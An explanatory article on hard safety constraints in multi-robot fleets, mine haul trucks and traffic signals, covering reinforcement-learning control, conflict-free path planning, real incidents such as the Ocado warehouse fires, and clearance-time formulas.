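# Safety constraints in the control of robot fleets, traffic and other multi-agent systems

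## Hard safety constraints, and how reinforcement learning controls many machines

Multi-agent control is the control of a system in which several decision-making units, called agents, act at once and affect one another. An agent may be a warehouse robot, a driverless car, or the computer that runs the signals at one intersection. Such systems have safety limits that operators may not trade for speed or output, because breaking them causes collisions, fires, injuries or blackouts. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a controller improves by trial and error, often beats older methods in simulation, but it is harder to establish whether it can respect these limits.

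Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, describe the motion of agent i with one equation: xᵢ⁺ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ, dᵢ, νᵢⱼ(xⱼ)). A robot's next state xᵢ⁺ depends on its current state xᵢ (position, speed), its action uᵢ, disturbances dᵢ such as a slippery floor, and νᵢⱼ, the influence of every other agent j. Without that last term, the equation would describe robots that don't affect one another. One central computer may choose all the actions, or each agent may choose its own from what it senses and what its neighbours transmit.

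### Agents, constraints and violations in a warehouse aisle

*Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses* (Hirayama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) points out that space-saving warehouses often have aisles one robot wide and dead-end workstations, with few places to wait without blocking another robot. Two robots that enter such an aisle from opposite ends will collide if both keep going, but if both stop, neither reaches its shelf. This is a deadlock, in which the agents block one another although none has broken a safety rule.

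Garg and colleagues distinguish safety, which requires that something bad never happens, from liveness, which requires that something good eventually does. A fleet that stays parked has no collisions but also gets nothing done, so a collision count means little without a throughput figure.

A hard constraint must hold at every moment and may not be traded for performance. A soft constraint can be traded against other goals, because the designer only penalises violations or limits them on average. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a mobile robot, for which a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per run and a hard one forbids ever hitting a pedestrian. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) adds a level between the two, where the constraint holds with a stated probability, and notes that real systems mix the levels. Motor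 limits, for example, are usually hard, while limits on where the robot may go are sometimes soft.

A violation is any moment when a constraint does not hold, whether or not harm follows. If robots in the aisle must stay half a metre apart and two come within 40 centimetres of each other, that is a violation even if neither is damaged.

Some constraints, such as obeying a speed limit or keeping clear of a fixed shelf, involve only one robot, which can satisfy them whatever the others do. Others are coupled constraints, which depend on the joint actions of several agents, so no agent can satisfy them alone. Examples are keeping two moving robots apart and staying within radio range of the rest of the fleet. The coupling is tighter in *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), where three warehouse robots carry a single large payload past an obstacle, because the payload's path depends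 on all three pushes together.

Engineers also need a safe state for the system to enter when a part fails. Electropedia (2023), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines this for energy-storage systems as a state in which no conditions can occur that might lead to intolerable risk. For a warehouse robot, the safe state is usually standstill with the brakes on. Reaching it takes time and floor space, and the other robots have to allow for both.

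### Two robots, head-on

Suppose two identical robots drive towards each other down the aisle at 3 m/s each. Each takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². A robot covers 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 m during the reaction time. Its braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a, or 9/4 = 2.25 m. Each robot therefore needs 2.85 m to stop, so both must begin to react while the gap between them is at least 5.7 m.

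The same figure follows from the pairwise rule of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*. They require that

distance − (closing speed)² / 2(αᵢ + αⱼ) ≥ Dₛ,

where αᵢ and αⱼ are the strongest braking each robot can manage and Dₛ is the clearance that must remain. The closing speed is 6 m/s and the combined braking 4 m/s², so with no clearance at all the braking distance is 36/8 = 4.5 m. The 0.2 seconds of reaction add 1.2 m. A required clearance of half a metre would raise the total to 6.2 m.

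The constraint is that the robots must not touch. Robots 5 m apart satisfy it, but if they are still approaching each other at full speed, braking can no longer prevent a collision. To keep their future positions safe, the controller has to restrict what the robots do now. With 3 m between them, for instance, each may travel at no more than about 2.1 m/s. If both robots react even a tenth of a second late, they have 0.6 m too little room to stop, and they collide at a closing speed of about 2.2 m/s.

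Engineers often soften a constraint instead of enforcing it strictly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes controllers that do this by adding a slack variable, a number measuring how far the controller may overstep, and penalizing it. In convex problems (roughly, those whose only minimum is the global one), a large enough penalty makes the softened controller behave exactly like the hard one whenever the constraint can be met, so it oversteps only when no permitted action exists. But the penalty doesn't keep robots from getting into such positions. At 5 m and full speed there is no permitted action, and the mistake came earlier, when everything still looked fine. Some warehouse planners guard against such mistakes over whole trips. In the family of methods that Hirayama and colleagues extend, a robot commits to a delivery only together with a checked retreat from its end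 point to a protected waiting place.

It is not enough for only one robot to brake, either. If one reacts on time at 5.7 m while the other carries on at 3 m/s, they collide about 1.1 seconds later at a closing speed of 4.2 m/s. If the first robot had braked sooner, the other would have hit it while it was standing still. A robot also cannot work out the safe gap from its own data alone. If the oncoming robot carries a heavy load and brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 5.1 m to stop, and the gap must be 7.95 m. Wang and colleagues built their method for such mixed fleets. Robots with stronger brakes take a larger share of the avoidance, and robots that lack data on their neighbours estimate the neighbours' abilities from local measurements.

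### Why some limits are hard

The clearest reason for hard constraints is that some damage cannot be undone. Exceeding a robot arm's torque limit even once can ruin the hardware, and exceeding a chemical plant's pressure limit can cause an explosion, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The case for hard constraints is weaker when recovery is possible. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them when a single violation is catastrophic, but accepts soft constraints in cases such as a slight overshoot in speed or exploration in a simulator, where nothing real can break.

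Harm also falls on people who gain nothing from the extra output and did not choose the robots' speed, such as the picker in the aisle. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes account of this in its 2001 framework, *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The framework's upper limit on the yearly risk of death is ten times stricter for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them than for workers.

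The effects of a safety violation can spread. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of an automated grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that fifteen engines and around 100 firefighters attended, and that around 800 staff were evacuated. The crews needed more than thirteen hours to bring the fire under control. Nobody was injured, and Ocado Group put the damage at less than 1% of the grid, with the site running again on 18 July. The effects can spread further in power grids, where Kushwaha and colleagues list large-scale blackouts among the possible results of letting voltage leave its permitted range.

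The last reason is that some harms cannot be offset by gains elsewhere. A warehouse can weigh one late parcel against ten early ones because the same business bears the loss and collects the gain. A crushed hand cannot be offset this way. HSE describes an equity-based criterion that gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection and makes any risk above the limit unacceptable, whatever the benefits. HSE also reports the criticism that regulators who apply this criterion alone base decisions on unrealistic worst cases and pay too much for the protection. Its own framework therefore applies the criterion only to the top band of risk, and even there exceptional reasons can justify accepting a risk.

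An engineer may object that no machine has zero risk, since even brakes fail. If "must hold at every moment" is taken literally, no constraint on a physical system is hard, and calling one hard only expresses a wish.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and says that every product keeps some residual risk. A hard constraint must therefore hold at every moment under stated assumptions about brakes, sensors and floor, and those assumptions must fail less often than a very low rate that engineers fix before the system runs. Such numerical targets are part of the evidence for safety. If the floor in the aisle is wet and both robots brake at 1 m/s² instead of 2, the safe gap is 10.2 m and the 5.7 m rule fails. The designer must either make that case rare enough to meet the target or plan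 for it.

ISO/IEC name cost effectiveness among the factors that help determine tolerable risk, so somebody has already traded safety against money, once, openly and subject to review. The controller should not make that trade-off again during operation, for example by narrowing a gap to save three seconds per trip when forty parcels are late, but a soft constraint allows it to.

### Reinforcement learning with one agent

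In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a score instead of specifying what the machine should do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained two wheeled robots this way to fetch finished parts from two machines and take them to a drop-off area in a six-by-six-metre arena.

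The state is the full situation at one instant, including where everything is, how fast it moves and which machine has a part ready. The observation is the portion of the state that a robot receives. Here it includes the robot's own position and velocity, the relative positions of the machines and the other robot, and distances from two laser scanners. The action is what the robot does next, here a velocity command along two axes, issued twenty times a second. Each action is followed by a reward, which is a single number. Abdalwhab and colleagues calculate it by adding eight terms, including rewards for collecting and delivering parts, small rewards for progress towards a target, and penalties for time taken, for starting a collision and for remaining in one.

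The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, here a neural network. An episode is one complete run of the task: 300 steps, or fifteen seconds, in which the machines can produce at most four parts. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum matters because the best immediate action can be a poor one overall. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, a review of RL for traffic signals, give the example of clearing one intersection only to cause congestion at the next.

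To discover better actions, the algorithm has to try some that it does not yet rate highly, which is called exploration. The factory policy outputs an average velocity and draws the actual command at random around it. A second network, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards the better ones. This cycle repeats over 500,000 steps, with 256 copies of the arena running in parallel.

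Early in training, the new policy collided more often than the older methods it was compared with, probably because it explored more aggressively, Abdalwhab and colleagues think. It became safer than the older methods only after about 250 episodes. Factory owners would not lend real robots for this kind of training, so it is done in a simulator, a program that imitates the physical system. Simulators make experience easy to collect, but as Chen and colleagues say, they never match reality perfectly. Engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap.

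This scheme treats a collision as a penalty inside a sum, which makes collision avoidance a soft constraint. If a delivery earned 1 point and a collision subtracted 50, a policy that gained 51 deliveries through one extra collision would score higher, and the algorithm would move towards it. A larger penalty would raise the number of deliveries needed to outweigh a collision, but a policy could still score higher by colliding if it gained enough deliveries.

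The trained policy averaged 1.69 collisions per episode, against 2.06 for MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, while delivering about twice as many parts. The count overstates physical contact because it records any overlap between safety circles drawn around the robots and other objects, counts a robot-robot overlap twice, and comes from the last 200 episodes of training, presumably with exploration still on. By the definition used here, though, each overlap still violates the clearance. Abdalwhab and colleagues also report a safety score, 1/(1 + collisions/parts handled), which rose from 0.67 to 0.81. This score is a reasonable measure of efficiency, but it lets higher throughput offset more collisions, so a fleet that collides twice as often and handles twice as many parts gets the same score.

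They then put the policy, unchanged, on two physical robots and report safe operation in seven one-minute runs. A speed cap of 0.5 m/s applied throughout. With the brakes and reaction time of the aisle example, that cap reduces the necessary gap from 5.7 m to about a third of a metre, so it is presumably part of the reason the runs were safe.

### Several agents learning at once

Researchers usually model a fleet as a Markov game rather than as a single agent, because a single agent would have too many actions to choose from. Ten robots with five possible moves each have 5¹⁰, nearly ten million, joint actions at every step. In a Markov game, each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward, and the next state depends on the present state and on all the agents' actions together. In a cooperative task, all the agents may share one reward.

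Real agents rarely observe the whole state. A signal controller observes only the queues at its own intersection, and a robot entering an aisle may not see what is coming around the far corner. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, models this by giving each agent a separate observation. Chen and colleagues rate it the hardest of the usual models to solve. Partial observation also makes safety harder to ensure, because a robot without information about another robot's speed or braking must either assume the worst and move very slowly, or guess.

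If each agent trains alone and treats the others as part of its environment, learning is harder because that environment keeps changing as the others learn. The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm has access to everything during training in the simulator, but afterwards each agent acts only on the information it receives itself. The critic in the factory system takes in both robots' observations and is needed only for training. Each physical robot then runs only its own copy of the policy.

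Decentralised control can still depend on a network. The factory robots send one another their positions and velocities over Wi-Fi, and messages get lost. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026) give each group of robots a predictor that fills in the missing data. A safety filter, separate from the learned policy, checks the proposed commands and changes those that would break a constraint. Their tests, like most in this field, were in simulation.

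Coupled constraints make learning harder. In the transport task of Zheng and colleagues, when the robots' shared payload comes too close to an obstacle, the simulator records one number for the whole team. If one robot should have pushed sideways while the other two were right to push forward, an algorithm that penalizes all three equally also corrects the two that were doing well. The corrections conflict, and the team ends in deadlock. Zheng and colleagues instead compute how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation and divide the penalty in proportion. With a violation of 0.3 and influences in the ratio 4:1:1, the robots receive penalties of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, which still average 0.3. In the transport task, this method succeeded safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods.

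The method needs a differentiable model of the physics, and it measures only the size of each robot's influence, not its direction. A robot that pushed hard to save the payload can therefore receive as much blame as one that pushed hard towards the obstacle. The underlying model, a constrained Markov game, also caps only the expected cost over many episodes, so avoiding any individual collision remains a soft constraint even when the penalty is apportioned correctly.

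## Robots on a shared floor: warehouses, ports and mines

Warehouses, container ports and mines run driverless vehicles on private ground, where one operator can set the rules for nearly everything that moves. Fleet software typically plans a route for every vehicle and then releases the floor to it piece by piece, while sensors and brakes on the vehicle guard against whatever the plan missed. Between them they have to enforce a handful of limits:

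- Only one robot may be in a cell at any time, a cell being one of the squares into which the planner divides the floor.
- Two neighbouring robots may not swap cells, because they would meet head-on at the line between them.
- Robots must stay clear of people, either because a fence keeps people out or because the robot stops before it reaches them.
- Loads and speeds must stay within the manufacturer's limits. The permitted load depends on how high the truck lifts it and where the load's centre sits.
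- A robot that loses contact with the controller for longer than a set time must stop.

The two rules about cells are coupled constraints, but one controller commands both robots, so it can satisfy them by planning. Keeping robots at a distance from people is harder because no controller can assign a route to a picker who steps into the aisle.

### Planning routes without conflicts

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the task of taking every robot from its start to its goal without collisions. Time runs in steps, and at each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. If πᵢ(t) stands for the cell of robot i at step t, then robots i and j have a vertex conflict when

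πᵢ(t) = πⱼ(t),

and a swapping conflict when

πᵢ(t+1) = πⱼ(t) and πⱼ(t+1) = πᵢ(t).

The planner has to check whether two robots will occupy the same cell and whether they will trade places. Robots that trade places are in different cells at every whole time step, so a check for shared cells alone would approve a plan in which they collide.

*Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), which collects the field's definitions, adds two more. In a following conflict, one robot enters a cell that another occupied a step earlier. In a cycle conflict, each robot in a ring moves into the next robot's cell at the same time. Forbidding following conflicts also rules out swaps and cycles, but planners often allow following because it lets a column of robots move forward together without an empty cell between each pair.

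One fast method, prioritised planning, routes the robots one after another and treats every route already chosen as a moving obstacle. The result may be far from the best plan for the fleet. Dunkel (2024) notes in *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* that finding the best plan is NP-complete. In practice, computing time can increase very rapidly as the fleet grows.

### One second late at a crossing

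A plan without conflicts keeps robots apart only if they follow it on time. Suppose robot A crosses a junction from west to east and robot B crosses it from south to north, in steps of one second. At second 4, A is in the junction and B is just south of it. During the next second A moves out and B moves in, so at second 5 only B is in the junction. The planner finds no vertex conflict and no swap. But if a wheel slips and A leaves one second late, A is still in the junction when B arrives on schedule at second 5, and they collide.

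One fix is to leave a time gap between robots. *CREST* (2026), a system in which robots rearrange warehouse shelves, starts from "1-robust" plans, which stay free of collisions if a movement runs one step late. Here, B would enter the crossing at second 6 instead of 5. But if A runs two seconds late, the robots still collide. A planner can widen the gap to any number of seconds, but then every robot loses that time at every crossing, even when nothing runs late.

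The controller could also make the whole fleet finish each step before any robot starts the next. This prevents collisions, but *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) points out that every robot must then move at the pace of the slowest. In a fleet of 1,000, if each robot independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running late in a given step, at least one delays the rest in about 63% of steps.

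### Keeping the order instead of the clock

The collision happened because B went in before A had come out. The controller can forbid that without using the time. It converts the finished plan into an action dependency graph (ADG), a record of which movements must finish before which others may start.

Dunkel, who credits the framework to Hönig and colleagues, describes each action by its start cell, end cell, planned step and robot. Arrows connect each robot's actions in sequence. An arrow also runs from one robot's action a to another robot's action b if a leaves the cell that b enters and the plan schedules a no later than b. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) explains that during the run, robots report each action when they finish it, and the controller hands out an action only when all actions with arrows leading to it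 are complete.

At the crossing, an arrow runs from A's exit to B's entry, so B may no longer move in while A is still moving out. If A is on time, B therefore starts at second 5 and arrives at second 6, one second later than planned. If A is one second late, B arrives at second 7, and if A is thirty seconds late, B arrives at second 36. The robots stay apart however long the delay lasts, provided that it ends and the original plan contained no shared cells, swaps or rings.

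Rings of robots can deadlock. If a plan has four robots rotate around a two-by-two block, each must enter the cell of the robot in front. The graph makes each robot wait for the one in front to leave, so none moves. The one-step gaps in *CREST* prevent this because every arrow between actions then runs from an earlier planned step to a later one, so the arrows cannot form a loop. Dunkel found that some ready-made plans in a public benchmark did produce such loops, because the planner did not account for the graph.

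The graph also has to be quick to build, since new orders arrive all day. A fleet of 900 robots with 100 actions each has 90,000 actions, and comparing every pair takes about eight billion checks. Dunkel instead keeps a time-sorted list of departures for each cell and draws an arrow only from the latest relevant one, because earlier departures are already linked to it in a chain. In tests with 150 to 900 robots, building the graph this way generally took under a second. The method also leaves at most one arrow from another robot into each action, so the robots exchange fewer messages. Dunkel also proves that planned waits are redundant. Without them, B can enter a cell as soon as A leaves it.

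A robot that asks to enter a cell must receive the answer while it still has room to stop. The aisle robot in the earlier example needs 2.85 m to stop from 3 m/s, so with one-metre cells it must hold permission for about the next three cells or begin to slow down.

When the order of passage is fixed, delays spread. If A breaks down in the crossing, B stops behind it, then the robot behind B, then any robot whose route runs through the cells where these are standing. B also has to wait at an empty crossing if the plan put A first and A is still thirty seconds away. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) addresses this with a switchable graph, in which the controller keeps recalculating the order and can let B go first, provided this doesn't create a loop. Reordering can't help a robot stuck behind a broken-down one in a narrow aisle, where somebody has to remove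 the obstruction or plan a new route.

A learned planner can work with this kind of execution. *LNS2+RL* (2024) uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to help find routes, but its robots still pass through shared cells in the order an ADG sets. A poor route from the learned part slows the robots down, but the graph still keeps them from colliding.

### Clearance on Ocado's grids

*Methods, systems and apparatus for controlling movement of transporting devices* (Stadie, Whelan and Brett, 2021), a patent owned by the British grocery-technology company Ocado, describes a similar division of labour. One unit chooses a route for each robot, a second reserves the route so that no two robots would overlap at any time, and a third clears the robot to travel one portion of the route.

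Much of the patent deals with lost messages. Each clearance takes effect at a stated future time, and the controller can withhold the next one until the robot has acknowledged the last. If no acknowledgement arrives within a set period, the controller cancels the reserved path and plans again once contact returns. If a clearance arrives after its start time, the robot ignores it and reports that it was late. A robot that loses contact should therefore reach the end of its cleared floor and stop. The controller can also calculate safe entry times for each cell, with margins for clock drift and for robots that do not move as the physics model predicts.

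*Hives of activity*, an article in the engineering magazine Ingenia about the Erith warehouse in 2020, describes how clearance worked there. When a robot left a square, it sent a notice that the square was free for another. Each of the two grids held more than 1,700 robots, which passed one another at 8 m/s with less than 10 mm between them. "We basically play chicken with them," an Ocado technology chief told CNN (2021). The controller contacted each robot ten times a second. Even if 8 m/s was the combined speed of two robots, each would have travelled 40 cm between messages at 4 m/s, so a last-moment command could hardly have corrected a bad clearance.

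Ocado's then chief technology officer, Paul Clarke, told Ingenia that a "machine learning-based system" orchestrated the robots, and Ocado Group (2026) still refers to AI orchestration software for a worldwide fleet of more than 17,000. Neither description makes clear which decisions are learned. The patent mentions machine learning as one way to optimise movements but describes clearance in terms of positions, speeds and braking ability. Learned software could therefore choose good routes without deciding which robot may enter a cell.

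### Scanners, brakes and safety standards

Mobile robots that work near people also have a safeguard that does not depend on the route plan, because someone may walk into the aisle unannounced. Typically, a laser scanner monitors a zone around the robot and triggers the brakes when something enters it, without waiting for the navigation software. Engineers call such a scanner safety-rated if they have shown that its dangerous failures are rare enough for the job.

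The international standard ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. It uses the term "virtual bumper" for a non-contact detector, unlike an ordinary bumper, which stops the truck only after contact. The standard also distinguishes a protective stop, which a device triggers, from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand.

According to the American National Standards Institute's summary of *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the brakes must be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. For the aisle robot at 3 m/s, that range must be at least 2.85 m. If its scanner reaches only 2 m, the robot may travel at no more than about 2.4 m/s. These figures assume the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 2.5 m in the 1.7 seconds the robot needs to stop from full speed.

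The brakes must also engage when the power fails or when the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The truck must stop if it exceeds its rated speed, and the load must stay in position even during an emergency stop. These requirements apply whether an engineer wrote the route planner or an algorithm learned it. A 2026 opinion article in the trade publication EHS Today is titled *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*.

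If Ocado's robots used scanners with a range of metres, they would constantly stop one another, so people stay off such grids instead. ISO calls this kind of enclosed space a confined zone. Its standard may not cover grid robots at all, because it excludes trucks steered only by rails or other mechanical guides.

In the United States, the R15.08 series has separate parts for those who build, install and use mobile robots. Under Part 1, according to ANSI, manufacturers must specify the robot's operating environment and reduce the risks of the robot itself in that environment. Part 1 dates from 2020 and was reaffirmed in 2026, when its prefix changed from ANSI/RIA to ANSI/A3 but its technical content stayed the same. Part 2, from 2023, covers robots adapted to a particular site, as well as whole fleets. A3 (2026), the industry association behind the series, published Part 3 in April. It covers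 users, who must manage changes to the robots and to the workplace. For example, a new rack that hides a doorway can make a robot dangerous even if its software hasn't changed.

### The fires at Erith and Andover

According to Ingenia's article, clearance keeps robots from colliding even if one breaks down. In July 2021, ten months after the article appeared, three robots collided and started the Erith fire.

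Two months later, in Ocado Group's *Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Tim Steiner explained part of what had happened. The company knew that robots occasionally collided, and its tests had shown that they could withstand that type of collision. At Erith, the two robots that collided also hit a third. In that kind of impact, the older model, unlike newer robots, could penetrate something it should not, though Steiner did not say what. So Ocado had planned for its collision avoidance to fail, but had not tested a collision involving a third robot.

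In his explanation, Steiner did not say why the first two robots collided. Clarke's description suggests that learned software was helping to run the Erith grid, but Steiner did not blame any software, and the fix was mechanical. While engineers modified the older robots, the company ran them more slowly and with more space around them, which reduced the site's capacity.

Although the damage to the grid was small, thousands of orders were cancelled or diverted at once, according to the trade magazine The Grocer. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that around 300,000 orders worth £35 million were lost over the following seven weeks, including orders from new customers for whom there was no capacity. That is about two weeks of Erith's normal output. The site reopened within three days, but only as a delivery depot, and the company did not expect full capacity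 before the end of November.

Ocado's earlier fire, at Andover in February 2019, began with an electrical fault rather than a collision. The fault, in a charging unit, set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) times the ignition at 01:41. The automatic detection system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves and switched the sprinklers off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. The first call to the fire service came about an hour after ignition.

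The building burned for four days and was a total loss. Firefighters could not reach the seat of the fire, deep in a grid not designed for human access. The company put the cost at £100 million, according to BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. The investigators' account does not mention a learned controller, and better collision avoidance would have made no difference. The robot was charging at the time, so stopping, the usual safe state for a moving robot, did not protect against this hazard.

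Ocado then removed the plastic lids and added heat sensors and local smoke detectors. Ocado Group credits fire measures, many from a 2019 safety review, with containing the later fire at Erith. The two fires are not a clean test of those measures, because they started differently and the sprinklers stayed on at Erith. Still, they are a good reason to plan for the consequences of a collision as well as to prevent one.

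### Haul trucks in mines

Mine operators have less control over the ground than warehouse operators do. In 2019 two autonomous trucks collided at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia. The state's mines regulator told the trade publication ATN that an unloaded truck had lost traction as a weather system passed over, and slid into the path of a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h, and nobody was hurt.

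BHP had a procedure for restricting speeds but had not applied it to the autonomous fleet, because the weather changed so suddenly. The regulator attributed the slide to the weather and did not mention a learned controller. Deciding which truck goes first does little good if a truck cannot stop where the controller expects it to. From 27 km/h, a truck that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 14 m to stop, while one that can brake at only 0.5 m/s² on a slippery road needs 56 m.

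Vehicles with human drivers add another difficulty. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe, describes a collision between an autonomous haul truck and a human-driven water cart. A control room operator had sent the truck around a turning loop that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The truck turned across the path of the oncoming cart. The cart had a display for following the truck's route, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The driver suffered minor injuries.

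The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. Even at 2 m/s², braking from that speed takes 31 m, plus 11 m for each second of response time. The regulator blames speed, response time and poor management of changes to the mine's roads. It does not list a learned controller among the causes. In New South Wales, the Resources Regulator (2025) includes the layout of vehicle areas, the separation of people from vehicles and collision-avoidance equipment in its list of critical controls against such collisions.

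A stopped autonomous truck is not always safe to approach. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss that began when a communications trailer failed. Some vehicles lost contact, and the system projected a protective bubble around them, which made two autonomous trucks nearby stop. These trucks were still connected, but two workers believed that they had lost contact and could not restart, and went to board them. When staff deactivated the last of the vehicles that had lost contact, the bubble disappeared and both trucks resumed their previous commands. They sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One worker got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

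The control system had one mode in which a truck was only pausing and another in which it was suspended and people could approach. The workers had not checked the indicator lights that showed which mode the truck was in. WorkSafe WA recommends that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make them recognisable in the field. Here again, the regulator does not name a learned controller among the causes.

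## Traffic signals: conflicting greens and clearance times

A traffic signal relies on drivers to react to its lamps, whereas a fleet controller can brake its robots directly. The main hard constraint at a junction is that two streams of traffic whose paths cross must not have right of way at the same time. The signal controller must also leave enough time between one green and the next for vehicles and pedestrians to clear the junction.

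### Phases and crossing times

A movement is the traffic that enters from one arm of a junction and leaves in one direction, such as cars that come from the north and turn left. Movements conflict when their paths cross. Engineers group movements that can run together into phases, and the controller chooses which phase comes next and how long it lasts. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, list eight phases for a junction in the German town of Lemgo:

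| Phase | Vehicles with green come from | Pedestrian crossings with green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nowhere (all red) | none |
| 2 | west and east | north and south |
| 3 | west and east | none |
| 4 | west | none |
| 5 | west, with priority for left turns | none |
| 6 | north and south | west and east |
| 7 | north and south | none |
| 8 | north | none |

Some of these phases contain partial conflicts, which drivers have to resolve themselves. In phase 3, a driver from the west turning left crosses the path of cars from the east and must wait for a gap. Phase 5 holds the cars from the east at red, so the same driver can turn freely.

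A minimum green time stops the controller from ending a phase before people can use it. In Lemgo, phase 2 must last at least 10 seconds before phase 3 may start, so that pedestrians can cross before their light turns red. Crossing time is the width of the road divided by walking speed, so at 1.2 m/s a 12 m road takes 10 seconds and a 20 m road almost 17. Someone who steps off the kerb in the last second of green needs as long to cross, so conflicting traffic has to wait for a clearance time after the pedestrian green ends.

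### Yellow and all-red

Vehicles need clearance time too. On a level road, engineers commonly calculate it with two formulas:

yellow = t + v/(2a)

all-red = (w + L)/v

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking deceleration, w the width of the crossing and L the length of the vehicle.

The first formula comes from the stopping distance, vt + v²/2a. A driver further away than this when the light turns yellow can stop at the line, but a closer driver needs enough yellow to reach the line at speed v. Dividing the stopping distance by v gives that time. The all-red interval then gives a car that enters at the last instant of yellow time to travel the width of the crossing plus its own length.

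If a driver travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) takes 1 second to react and brakes at 3.05 m/s², the car needs 45.6 m to stop, and the yellow should last about 3.3 seconds. If the crossing is 20 m wide and the car is 6 m long, the all-red should last about 1.9 seconds.

Suppose a controller cuts the yellow to 2.5 seconds. A driver who is 40 m from the line when the yellow appears has too little room to stop and reaches the line after 2.9 seconds, when the light is already red. Every driver between about 35 and 46 m away must, through no fault of their own, either run the red light or brake harder than the formula assumes and risk being hit from behind. If the controller also cuts the all-red to half a second, the cross traffic gets its green after 3 seconds, when the car that was 40 m away is less than 2 m past the line and still has nearly the whole junction to cross.

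In a 90-second cycle with four phases, yellow and all-red take up about 21 seconds, nearly a quarter of the total. Training that rewards only shorter delays would therefore favour cutting these times. To prevent this, designers usually let a learned policy choose phases and leave the clearance times to conventional software.

The right values also depend partly on judgement. A lorry 16 m long needs 2.6 seconds to clear the same crossing, and a cyclist at 5 m/s needs more than four seconds. According to Müller and Sabatelli, German practice is to calculate a separate time for each pair of conflicting flows, based on speeds, types of road user and junction layout. Chen and colleagues point out that the US federal manual leaves yellow and all-red times to "engineering judgement", and that state recommendations can be arbitrary.

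### Queues that reach the next junction

Each junction's controller can prevent conflicting greens at its junction on its own, but queues depend on several controllers. If two junctions are 300 m apart and each waiting car takes up 7.5 m, a lane between them holds 40 cars. If the second junction stays red while the first keeps sending traffic, the queue grows back into the first junction. Cars that entered there on green then stop in the middle and block the cross traffic when its green comes. All-red time doesn't solve this, because the formula assumes that cars keep moving at speed v.

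Four such queues around a city block can form a ring in which each waits for the next to move. This is the same deadlock as four robots trying to rotate around a two-by-two block. Because of this, researchers often model a network of signals as a multi-agent system, with one agent per junction.

A learned controller would have to fit into the control structure that real signal networks already have. Chen and colleagues describe three levels of control. A traffic management centre sets policy, a master controller coordinates a small area, and a local controller runs each junction. About 90% of signal systems in the United States work this way.

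### The conflict monitor

Even a correct program cannot rule out conflicting greens, because a short circuit can light a lamp that the controller has switched off. Signal cabinets therefore commonly contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that measures the voltages on the lamp outputs. Engineers configure it with a list of the greens that may appear together. If it detects two greens that may not, it waits a fraction of a second to rule out electrical noise, then disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the signals to flashing red or yellow. Drivers then treat the junction as if it had stop or give-way signs, usually until a technician has found the fault and reset the monitor.

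Flashing operation is the safe state of a junction. Traffic moves slowly, but no two drivers get conflicting green lights. Flashing needs electricity, so in a power cut the lamps go dark, and human drivers and driverless cars have to cross the junction without any signal.

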